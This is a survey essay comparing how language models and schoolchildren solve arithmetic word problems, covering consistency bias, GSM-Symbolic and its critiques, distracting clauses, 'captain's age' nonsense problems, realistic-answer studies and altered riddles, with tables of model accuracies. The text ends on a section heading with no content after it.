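The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar. Although they instructed the model to fix only the language, it sometimes rewrote an inconsistent sentence as a consistent one with the same meaning. They took this as an early sign of the bias they were looking for and filtered those problems out. Three of the researchers also checked 100 pairs by hand and found no errors.

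The final test had 500 pairs. For each model, they calculated the average difference in accuracy:

difference = (1/500) × Σ (C*ᵢ* − I*ᵢ*),

where C*ᵢ* is 1 if the model solved the consistent version of pair *i* and 0 if it didn't, and I*ᵢ* is the same for the inconsistent version. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model they tested, solved 452 of the consistent problems and 362 of the inconsistent ones, or 90.4 percent against 72.4 percent. The difference is 90/500, or 18 percentage points.

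They tested eleven models that had to answer immediately, and tested the same eleven plus GPT-4 Turbo with an instruction to reason step by step first. Accuracy was higher on problems with consistent wording in all 23 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 20. The table shows some of the results as percent accuracy, first on consistent problems and then on inconsistent ones.

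| Model | Immediate answer | Gap | With written reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 16.4 / 11.8 | 4.6 | 67.0 / 28.6 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 / 14.2 | 3.4 | 61.8 / 33.6 | 28.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.4 / 21.8 | 1.6 | 85.4 / 71.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.2 / 22.8 | 9.4 | 89.2 / 87.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 90.4 / 72.4 | 18.0 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy on both kinds of problem for every model in the table that took both tests, but it helped much more with consistent wording. The gap grew for ten of the eleven models. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that gets only 16 percent right can't have a gap of 38 points. That isn't the whole explanation, though. Llama 2 13B Chat lost 28 percent of its accuracy to inconsistent wording when it answered immediately, and 57 percent when it reasoned first. If a model begins its solution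 with the wrong relation between the piles, everything it writes afterwards builds on that line. (Whether the written lines are what produced the answer is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception. With written reasoning, it did better on inconsistent problems than the newer GPT-4 Turbo. It had also corrected the problems' grammar, so the wording may have suited it, but that's only a guess.

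The difficulty seemed to come from the text rather than the arithmetic. Children find subtraction harder when they have to borrow, as in 22 − 3. Opedal and colleagues tested language models for the same effect, using three-digit numbers, and found it to be significant in only one of 23 comparisons.

### Where the models' gap could come from

Opedal and colleagues think training data is the most plausible cause. People prefer consistent wording, so they may use it more often when they write word problems, and a model trained on those problems would get more practice with it. Nobody outside the companies knew exactly what the models had trained on, so the researchers looked through three public collections of word problems that were probably in the training data. They found 15 consistent comparisons and 3 inconsistent ones.

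A keyword rule would choose the right operation in five out of six of those problems. The imbalance is probably real, because if wording were evenly split, a result at least this lopsided in favour of consistent wording would turn up about once in 265 tries. But with only 18 problems, its size is much less certain. If we treat the 18 as a random sample, the true share of consistent wording could be anywhere from about 59 to 96 percent. These collections are also a tiny part of the text a language model processes.

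Alternatively, models and people may process the text in a similar way and make mistakes at the same step. Opedal and colleagues consider this less plausible but can't rule it out. They also discuss whether the gap is evidence against the idea that a language model builds something like a situation model. A solver that pictured the piles shouldn't be affected by the wording, but they cite eye-tracking evidence that people who show the consistency effect may be more likely to build a model of the problem than people who don't. The rival explanation for pupils therefore applies to language models too, and the gap alone can't show which approach a model used.

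They also tested some of the models on the original 1995 problems and found no significant effects. That isn't surprising, because with just eight pairs, only a very large gap would be statistically significant.

### New names and new numbers

A better-known paper from the same year, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), changed the surface details of problems in another way. It started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that developers often use to compare models. Because the questions are public, a model may have been trained on them and their answers. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 of the questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks, then filled each template in 50 different ways. This produced 5,000 new questions that need the same steps as the originals.

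This tests for a different shortcut. If a problem contains the word "altogether", so do all 50 versions, and a solver who adds on seeing that word will get all of them right or all of them wrong. A lower score on the new versions can show that a model remembered particular questions, but not that it uses keywords.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 of them scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new ones, by more than the usual spread between sets. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. The researchers suggested that the models were matching questions to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning.

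They also made a variant in which each question has an extra clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Two of the models subtracted the five and answered 185. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

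| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The connection with keywords is much closer here. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models often took a statement about a "discount" to mean multiplication, whatever the context. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that come to $291, and the question asks how much he should pay now, with an extra clause saying that prices were 10 percent lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause generally didn't help, although a few of the weaker models improved.

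### Were the drops real?

Changing only the names and numbers mostly didn't lower models' scores, or at least the data couldn't show a drop. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If Phi-3.5-mini gets 88 of them right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 93 percent, which includes the 82.1 percent it scored on the new questions. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, only 3 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a drop across the models as a group.

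They also found that the new questions could be harder. One original problem was about 62 toys, but its template drew totals only from 100 to 500, and larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely. For that template, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations right 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test.

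Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this treats an answer as something like a coin toss, whereas somebody who understands a question should get it right whatever the characters' names are. They accepted that their results aren't significant on their critics' assumptions. Their reply has some force when only the names change, but less when the numbers change too, because a pupil can understand a problem and still get 147 + 562 wrong.

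Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, settled some of this by running 20 of the original models again. They fitted a statistical model in which every question has its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b*V + *c*γ.

Here *a* is the starting level for that question, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and γ measures the size of the numbers. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text, so a problem with 8 and 3 has a γ of about 1.4 and one with 80 and 30 has about 3.4. If *b* is clearly negative, the model does worse on new versions of the same question even after allowing for bigger numbers.

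When the analysis left out number size, performance changed significantly for 8 of the 20 models. Contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, the numbers in the new questions tended to be larger, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to see what made the remaining drops disappear. One small model recovered when the examples listed what was given and what to find under separate headings, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. Another recovered when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Only two models had drops that they could not explain except by patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models were fairly small and old, so these results can't describe the best models of 2026.

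A program doesn't help a solver who has misunderstood the problem. If the model writes 8 + 3 when the problem requires 8 − 3, the computer will return 11. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), having the model write code for a computer to run was the method least robust to the new names and numbers.

Newer tests avoid the problem of larger numbers by keeping the values the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters the same 100 original questions without changing their meaning. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of questions that differ only in the names or only in the format of a number, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" when a model gets the original right and the new version wrong.

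Flips can occur even when the wording has no effect. A solver that slips at random on one question in ten, whatever the wording, will get the original right and the new version wrong in about 9 of 100 pairs, and do the opposite in about 9 others. Counting only the first kind would wrongly attribute about 9 errors to the wording. Subtracting one count from the other gives the average difference that Opedal and colleagues used.

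### Irrelevant clauses and current models

The drop from irrelevant clauses held up under the statistical criticism, and Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for all 25 models. A different objection is that some of the clauses may not be irrelevant. A reader told that five kiwis are small might reasonably decide that those five aren't supposed to count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, a drop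 not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The gap has closed for clauses that clearly don't matter. Surprisingly, it also closed for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Better training can't be the reason for that model, so the questions must have been a large part of the problem.

However, the filter may have favored the models, because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous and may have removed just those that language models tend to get wrong. One rejected clause reads "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". If the problem gives this month's price and asks about this month, a teacher would expect a pupil to ignore that clause. Opus 4.6 acted as a second judge, and the two agreed rather poorly, with one keeping 12 percent of the clauses and the other 36 percent. But the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection. With 117 questions, the test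 could miss a drop of three or four points, but not one of thirty.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Opedal and colleagues' 500-pair test on current models. The gap has very probably closed on problems as short as theirs too, because a model that gets almost everything right can show only a small gap. Good scores on old tests should be read with some caution, though. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier ones had made on classic tests of human bias, but the researchers suspected that the models might have recognised the questions. Models might also recognise the 1995 word problems, so anyone running such a test today would do better to write new ones.

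Wording still matters on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage added to the questions. The passage made 37 of them less accurate. It also made models without a reasoning mode slightly more likely to repeat the same final answer over five rounds, so getting the same answer from such a model again does not guard against the error. For smaller models, information that is merely distracting can be enough to lower accuracy. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) tested small reasoning models on mathematics and found that adding distracting information reduced accuracy more than any other change, including shuffling some of the words.

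The recent test most like the apple problem is a logic test about things standing in a line. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the logic the same and replaces "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right". The score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 93.1 to 70.9 percent. It answered "yes" to 78 percent of the left-and-right questions, when "yes" was correct for only half, so the new words seem to have triggered a habit of agreeing. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B instead became more consistent across equivalent versions of a question.

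The same researchers also tested invented words, which have no keyword rules associated with them. When made-up comparatives replaced words like "taller", the Qwen model still got about 87 percent right. For made-up direction words, the researchers supplied the rule for reversing a statement, the same kind of step that leads from "Alice has 3 more than Bob" to "Bob has 3 fewer than Alice". Accuracy on equivalent versions was still only 54.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

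## Keeping familiar words and changing what the problem requires

A researcher can also keep the wording familiar and change what the problem requires. Suppose Chris walks 8 kilometres in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, and the question is how far he walked. This is a standard problem, meaning that a solver can answer it by applying ordinary operations to the numbers given, in this case 8 + 15 = 23. Now suppose Bruce lives 17 kilometres from his school, Alice lives 8 kilometres from the same school, and the question is how far apart they live. This problem looks just as routine, but 17 + 8 = 25 is right only if the school lies directly between their homes. If they live in the same direction from the school, the answer is 17 − 8 = 9. The problem doesn't give the directions, so the distance could be anything from 9 to 25 kilometres.

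The question about Bruce and Alice is a problematic problem, one where the routine calculation gives a wrong answer because facts about the real world matter or because the question can't be answered from the text. A solver who has pictured the two homes should respond differently, perhaps by asking where they are or giving a range of answers, but one who goes straight from the numbers to a calculation has no reason to.

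A good answer here is stronger evidence of understanding than a good answer to an ordinary word problem, because a pupil can't reach it by following a keyword rule. A bad answer is harder to interpret, because the pupil may not have thought about the homes, or may have thought about them and decided that a maths test requires a number.

### The captain's age

The most famous problematic problem comes from *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?*, by the elementary-school team at IREM de Grenoble (1980). The team explained that its members, who did research on mathematics teaching, had all assumed that children check whether the information in a problem fits the question. To make sure, one of them gave 97 pupils this problem: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat, so how old is the captain? Of these pupils, 76 (78 percent) worked out an age from the two numbers. They were in the French classes CE1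 and CE2, which correspond to second and third grade, although Strohmaier and colleagues describe them as first- and second-graders.

The team then wrote six more problems like it and gave them to 13 classes, adding the question "What do you think of this problem?" The older pupils in the table were in the equivalent of fourth and fifth grade.

| Response | Younger pupils (171) | Older pupils (118) |
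|---|---|---|
| Gave an age and expressed no doubt | 127 | 23 |
| Gave an age but expressed doubt | 16 | 13 |
| Said that the question has no answer | 20 | 74 |
| Guessed an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 |
| Left the sheet blank | 8 | 3 |

The Grenoble team summed this up by saying that about three quarters of the younger pupils and about a third of the older ones found "the captain's age". The team included pupils who expressed doubt in the second figure but not in the first. When they are included in both, the figures are 84 and 31 percent, so the improvement with age was larger than the summary suggests.

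Some of the pupils who calculated were clearly thinking about the story. In one class of 28, nine said that they couldn't find the age of a captain with 36 sheep, 10 of which fall into the water. The same nine then answered that a teacher whose classroom has 7 rows of 4 tables is 28 years old. The size of the number can't explain this, since 36 − 10 = 26 is a plausible age for a captain. Two of the nine complained that the first problem was about sheep but its question was about a captain. A classroom does have a teacher, and one boy found that problem "less silly".

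An older pupil, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, considered three operations. The pupil thought 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120 were too big, but 125 ÷ 5 = 25 seemed all right. The question has no keyword to translate into an operation. The pupil chose division using knowledge of how old shepherds are, but still didn't object to the question.

### Buses and planks

Nobody can answer the captain problem, so it tests only whether pupils will refuse. Other problematic problems have a sensible answer that differs from the routine one. One example is the army bus problem, which became famous through a US national assessment of mathematics reported in 1983. *Students’ suspension of sense making in problem solving* (Carotenuto, Di Martino and Lemmi, 2021) gives a version with 450 soldiers and buses that hold 36 each. The division gives 12.5, but the army needs 13 buses.

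Italy's 2016 national assessment included a similar question for fifth-graders, about delivering 62 cars on transporters that carry at most 10. Given four answers to choose from, 40.5 percent of pupils picked 6.2 transporters and 35.8 percent picked the correct answer, 7.

Two studies systematically tested pupils on many such problems. Brian Greer tested 13- and 14-year-olds in Northern Ireland in 1993, and Lieven Verschaffel, Erik De Corte and Sabine Lasure tested 10- and 11-year-olds in Flanders in 1994. According to *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, by De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, pupils took a written test in an ordinary mathematics lesson. The test paired each problematic problem with a standard one, as the problem about Bruce and Alice was paired with the one about Chris. A pupil who failed only the problematic one could evidently do the arithmetic.

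In the plank problem from the Flemish study, Steve buys 4 planks, each 2.5 metres long, and pupils must work out how many 1-metre planks he can saw from them. A pupil who multiplies gets 4 × 2.5 = 10, but each plank yields only two 1-metre pieces, with half a metre left over, so the answer is 8. In another item, which the Colorado Department of Education passes on to teachers, someone mixes a jug of water at 80°F with a jug at 40°F. A pupil who adds the temperatures gets 120°F, which is hotter than either jug.

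The researchers counted a reaction as "realistic" even if the pupil wrote the routine answer, as long as the pupil added a comment about the real situation. Even so, only 17 percent of the Flemish pupils' reactions to the problematic problems were realistic. Pupils reacted realistically far more often to two of the ten problems, at 49 and 59 percent, so the other eight averaged about 8 percent. Researchers found the same pattern in Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Venezuela. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Mathematical Modeling, Sense Making, and the Common Core State Standards*, discusses a shelf-building version in which each of two five-foot boards gives two two-foot shelves. He says 70 percent of students answer five instead of four.

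### Not understanding, or playing along

One explanation is that these pupils never build a situation model, so nothing about offcuts or empty bus seats ever comes up.

The other explanation is that pupils understand the problem well enough but give the number they think school expects. The French researcher Guy Brousseau called the unspoken expectations between a teacher and a class the didactic contract. The teacher sets questions that have answers, and the pupils find those answers using what they have learned. A child in the Grenoble study came close to describing this contract. Told that he had 10 red pencils in his pocket and asked how old he was, he answered 20. When the adult pointed out that he knew he wasn't 20, he agreed but said it was the adult's fault for not giving him the right numbers.

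In 1991 Schoenfeld gave the behaviour its usual English name, the suspension of sense-making. De Corte and colleagues list beliefs that would produce it, such as that every problem a teacher sets makes sense, has one exact numerical answer, and almost certainly requires all the numbers in it. They admit there was little direct evidence that pupils hold these beliefs. But if pupils do, calculating is sensible, because it nearly always earns the mark.

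It may earn the mark even on a problematic problem. In a 1997 study, Verschaffel, De Corte and Inge Borghart gave seven of these problems to 332 student teachers, who gave unrealistic answers 52 percent of the time. When the student teachers marked pupils' answers, they gave full credit to 56 percent of the unrealistic answers but only 47 percent of the realistic ones. With markers like these, a pupil who gives the realistic answer that Steve gets 8 planks does slightly worse, on average, than one who answers 10.

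Interviews show that some pupils understand the real situation in a word problem but ignore it to follow the conventions of school maths. When asked why she had done this, one 13-year-old in Northern Ireland said, "I know all these things, but I would never think to include them". She explained that maths is about getting sums right.

Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018) tried to change what pupils thought was expected by changing the lesson in *I added the numbers, it's math!* They gave five captain-type problems to third- and fourth-graders at a bilingual school in Berlin, 24 in a mathematics class and 24 in a language class. The mathematics class got a cover page with equations and the words "mathematical test", while the language class got one with puzzle pieces and "problem solving test". On average, pupils calculated an answer to 2.87 of the five problems in the mathematics class and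 2.33 in the language class. The difference wasn't significant, but with so few pupils, the data are compatible with anything from slightly more calculated answers in the language class to one and a half fewer out of five.

In one problem, Marko has 150 friends and Lukas has 23, they give a party together, and pupils have to work out how many songs they will sing. In the group interviews afterwards, a pupil who had added the numbers in a problem like this saw what was wrong as soon as the researcher read it aloud: "when you read it to me then of course, I get it". By their own account, the pupil hadn't been thinking at all, rather than playing along. Another had written a number because it was a maths test and "we have to answer every question". The researcher had told both classes to leave nothing blank, which probably contributed. In the language class, one pupil started calculating, reread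 the problem and crossed it out, and another did the sum and put a question mark after it.

Carotenuto and colleagues found that a wrong answer can also reflect reasonable thinking. They gave the Italian problem about the car transporters to 134 pupils in grades 6 to 8, with an hour to solve it and explain their reasoning. About a third still chose 6.2. Some of these pupils meant six full transporters and another one carrying the last 2 cars, which is correct, although 6.2 is the wrong way to write it. One pupil marked both 7 and 6.2, explaining that half a truck doesn't exist but that the division gives 6.2. When the researchers gave the problem to another 139 pupils without the answer choices, only 5.8 percent wrote 6.2. So the test had probably prompted many of the 6.2 answers by listing 6.2 as a choice.

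If the didactic contract is the obstacle, changing the instructions should help. In *Courrier*, a letter to one of the journals that had printed the captain study, Antonin described a problem she gave her 20 pupils, who were in the equivalent of second grade. She wrote on the board that a class has 12 boys and 15 girls and asked how old the teacher is. The pupils were asked to come and whisper what they thought of the problem, and didn't have to answer it. Six told her at once that it was impossible or funny, and six more came up later, looking worried, to say they couldn't do it. Only two added the numbers and confidently announced 27. A week later, she gave the pupils a sheet of possible and impossible problems and told them to cross out the impossible ones. All but one recognised the impossible problems, although a few also crossed out possible ones.

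This was a single class whose teacher deliberately encouraged critical thinking. In three larger studies, researchers warned pupils that some problems might be unsolvable and invited them to mark those problems and explain why. De Corte and colleagues report that this had weak effects at best.

The difference probably lies in the problems. Hearing that some questions have no answer is nearly enough for a pupil to reject a captain's age calculated from sheep. To get the planks right, the pupil has to imagine Steve sawing and account for the offcuts, and a warning isn't enough for that. Some of the errors could come from playing along, which would matter more for the captain problem, and others from not understanding, because a missing situation model would matter more for the planks.

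A more realistic task seems to help with both. In a 1997 study, Thomas DeFranco and Frances Curcio asked 20 sixth-graders how many 40-seat buses 328 senior citizens would need, and 2 answered correctly. A month later, the same children had to order minivans by telephone to take 32 classmates to a party, with five to a van, and 16 ordered enough. Some of the gain came from easier arithmetic, as 32 ÷ 5 is simpler than 328 ÷ 40. But 12 of the 18 wrong answers to the bus problem came from mishandling the remainder, so easier arithmetic can't explain most of the improvement.

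### Solvers that could do without the question

Schoenfeld also describes a researcher who told children a story about a drive to Frankfurt, with numbers in it but no question. Kindergartners thanked him for the story. From second to sixth grade, more pupils each year combined some of the numbers and gave him an answer.

In 2021, Arkil Patel, Satwik Bhattamishra and Navin Goyal did nearly the same thing with computer programs. They deleted the questions from the problems in MAWPS and ASDiv, two collections of school word problems that researchers used for testing. Strohmaier and colleagues report that the programs of the time still answered between 60 and 80 percent of the problems correctly.

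A program can guess the missing question from the rest of the text. If a text says that Alice had 8 apples and gave 3 to Bob, the question is very probably how many she has left, and the answer is 5. But it could have been how many the two of them have together, which is impossible to say without knowing how many Bob had. The result shows that a high score on those collections was no evidence that a program had read the question. It doesn't show that the programs ignored questions when they had them, since a person who understood everything could also guess 5.

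Patel and his colleagues responded with SVAMP, a set of variations on existing problems designed to be less predictable. OpenAI's GPT-3 soon solved 66 percent of it, not much below its 70 percent on ASDiv, and recent models make hardly any errors on its ordinary problems.

Other researchers targeted the belief that a solution uses every number in the problem. GSM-IC, from 2023, adds an irrelevant number to problems from GSM8K. In one example, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and her mother's monthly rent is $10. Lucy's balance is $76, and the rent doesn't affect it. One version of GPT-3 got about 80 percent of these problems right.

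Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, object that such additions are too easy to spot. One older test inserts the humidity of a pet shop into a problem about how many cats it has left after a sale. A solver could learn that sentences about humidity never matter and ignore them without understanding the problem, which would just be a keyword rule for leaving things out. Yang and colleagues had a language model write additions that belong to the story instead. Albert buys 2 large pizzas of 16 slices and 2 small ones of 8, and the text mentions that a medium pizza has 12. He eats 2 × 16 + 2 × 8 = 48 slices, because he didn't buy a medium one. Their instructions also rule out "but" and "however", words that give the irrelevance away. (The clause about smaller kiwis in *GSM-Symbolic* began with "but",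 and models fell for it anyway.)

### Classic classroom problems on five models

Most of these tests contain only problems that computer scientists wrote or adapted for computers. Strohmaier and colleagues also used problems from classroom research. They gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. SVAMP and GSM8K supplied 100 problems each. Another 48 were typical of mathematics education, including 20 from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and 20 new problems with the same mathematics as the PISA ones. The last 39 were classic problems, such as the captain, the planks and the shared balloons, and most of them were problematic.

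Each model attempted each problem five times, producing 7,175 solutions. The only instruction was "You're solving a mathematical word problem". A researcher coded every solution by hand, and a second person independently coded 8 percent of them, with good agreement.

They sorted the problems into four types, and what counted as an acceptable answer depended on the type.

| Type | Example | Problems | Acceptable answer |
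|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 cookies in 4 equal bags. How many in each? | 213 | The calculated one |
| Contextual | How many 1-metre planks can Steve saw? | 27 | One that takes the real situation into account |
| Weird | A third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. How many is that? | 20 | Anything except a mistake |
| Nonsensical | How old is the captain? | 27 | One that repairs the problem or declines to answer |

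The solutions fell into five categories. A "wrong" solution contained an ordinary error, and a "solved" one applied the routine calculation correctly, whether or not the problem called for it. In a "noticed" solution, the model remarked on the difficulty but calculated anyway. GPT-4.1, for example, found that Jill had −3 peaches, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math". In an "addressed" solution, the model changed the problem or made an assumption to get a sensible answer. For example, o3 wrote in one solution that people stop buying Christmas cards after Christmas, so a shop's sales for the following months should be about zero. In a "declined" solution, the model wrote that no meaningful answer was possible.

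These are the percentages of acceptable answers.

| Model | Classic problems | Mathematics education | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.8 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 92.4 |

The models solved almost all the standard problems. The best, o3, solved all 213 in all five runs. It also got every PISA problem right, while 15-year-olds had averaged 41 percent on them.

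On the classic problems, however, GPT-5 gave an unacceptable answer to one in five, and it had only one more acceptable answer than o3 out of 195. Accuracy varied a lot with the kind of trap. On contextual problems, the share of solutions that took the real situation into account rose from 47 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 85 percent for o3. On nonsensical problems, every model declined to answer only about a third of the time, mostly when the question obviously had nothing to do with the story, as with the captain. When the nonsense was less obvious, the models often answered anyway. Even o3 simply calculated an answer in 29 percent of its attempts at nonsensical problems.

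The scores in the SVAMP column stop rising after GPT-4o mini because some of the problems are not standard. Strohmaier and colleagues had expected all 100 to be standard, but found that 17 were weird and 9 nonsensical. o3 made no errors on standard problems, so all 42 of its unacceptable SVAMP answers out of 500 must have come from those 26. A program that compares numbers with the published answer key would probably have marked most of the 42 correct.

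That matters for training as well as testing. Suppose a developer rewards a model for matching the answer key on one of the nine nonsensical problems, and two of the model's four solutions calculate the keyed answer while the other two decline to answer. By the formula in the apple example, the solutions that calculate get a push of +1 and the ones that decline get −1. Strohmaier and colleagues suspect that something like this has happened on a larger scale. GSM8K appeared in 146 of the 213 studies they reviewed, and collections like it contain very few problems that a solver should question or refuse to answer. De Corte and colleagues similarly blame pupils' habits on textbook problems that can all be solved by calculation.

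### Where the marking is debatable

Some of the unacceptable answers may have been reasonable. In Greer's rope problem, a man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 metres apart and has only pieces 1.5 metres long. Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8 pieces, but tying them together uses up rope. The five models gave one acceptable answer in 25 attempts, from GPT-5. Nine pieces would leave 1.5 metres for eight knots and for fastening the ends, which should be enough for thin rope but not for thick, so the right response is "more than 8". The answer "8, ignoring the knots" recognises that knots use up rope but interprets the question differently.

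A swimming problem has the same difficulty. Sven's record for 50 metres breaststroke is 54 seconds, and the question is how long he takes for 200 metres. Four times 54 seconds is 216 seconds. He will be slower than that, but nobody can calculate by how much, so a solver can only estimate the time or give 216 seconds as a lower limit.

If a model answers 216 and adds that Sven would tire, the solution fits the category "noticed", which doesn't count as acceptable for a contextual problem. In the 1994 study, the same answer from a pupil would have counted as a realistic reaction. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore marked the models more strictly than Verschaffel and colleagues had marked the children. More lenient marking could only have raised GPT-5's score of 80 percent. That score isn't directly comparable with the pupils' 17 percent, though, because nearly half of the 39 classic problems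 were nonsensical.

How researchers classify a problem also affects which answers they accept. "I can't tell without knowing where they live" is an excellent answer to the problem about Bruce and Alice. Researchers would accept it if they classified the problem as nonsensical, because information is missing, but not if they classified it as contextual, where declining to answer doesn't count. The good agreement between the two coders shows that they applied the categories in the same way, but not that the categories were fair.

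Critics of the classroom research raise a similar objection. Carotenuto and colleagues point out that in real life, anyone would first ask why Steve bought 2.5-metre planks when he needed 1-metre ones. In the transporter problem, the smallest number needed is really 1, because one transporter could deliver all the cars in seven trips. Solvers of problems like these are expected to be realistic only up to a point, and they have to guess where that point is.

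Other features of the test probably inflated the models' scores. The captain problem and others like it are famous, so the models may well have seen them in training, along with explanations of the trick. The researchers wrote new versions of the PISA problems to guard against this, but used the classic ones as published. On the other hand, they did not hint that a problem might be faulty, and they think that prompting the models to check for this would very likely help. Antonin's pupils did better when given such an instruction, but some also began to reject good problems, so a fair test of a warning would also need plenty of standard problems.

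### Altered riddles

Newer models have also shown the opposite mistake, looking for a trick where there isn't one. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and then rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is three days after he arrived.

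They gave both versions to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. The models averaged 84.9 percent on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. The 100 people who took the same test averaged 50.5 percent on the real riddles and 80.5 percent on the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 percent were clever reinterpretations where the plain reading was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the plain reading, while each of the other models still gave clever reinterpretations in more than a third of its answers.

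A few of these questions are also debatable. One altered riddle describes a boat with more than one person on board and asks, "How is that possible?" People don't normally ask that about ordinary events, so the question implies there is something to explain. A model that answers as if there were a trick is responding as the pupils did to the captain problem, as if whoever asked had a reason. Fascendini and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting unexpected answers that made logical sense, but the gap remained.

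A bigger limitation is that none of the models reasoned in writing before answering. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and the researchers didn't use the models' extended reasoning modes. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did reason first in the test with the classic problems, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The riddle scores may also be a poor guide to how current models perform when they can reason before answering.

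The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40 percent of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. Some models completed up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorised a riddle well, its odds of solving the original were about 1.4 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were about a quarter lower. This drop is hard to explain as mere politeness about an odd question, because an unfamiliar riddle invites a trick answer just as much as a familiar one. The comparison with people is less informative because few of them recognised the riddles, and the researchers excluded the answers of those who did.

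## Right answers produced by wrong rules

Rewording a problem, or changing what it requires, can make a shortcut fail. When the shortcut succeeds, it produces what language model researchers call a false positive, a solution with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets 1/4, which happens to be right. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

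A lucky guess is different, because a pupil who writes 1/4 without any method has no faulty rule to repeat. A harmless slip is different too. A pupil who correctly divides 16 and 64 by 16, then writes 4 × 16 = 68 when checking the answer, has still used a sound method. An unusual but valid method can look worse than either. To work out 63 − 29, a pupil might take 9 from 3 to get −6, take 20 from 60 to get 40, and add the results to get 34. A teacher who expects borrowing could mistake this for the common error of taking 3 from 9 because 9 is bigger, which gives 46.

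The next problem helps to tell these pupils apart. The guesser will probably get it wrong, with no predictable error. The pupil who slipped and the one with the unusual method will probably get it right. The pupil who crosses out digits will usually get it wrong, and anybody who knows that pupil's rule can predict the wrong answer.

### Benny and the answer key

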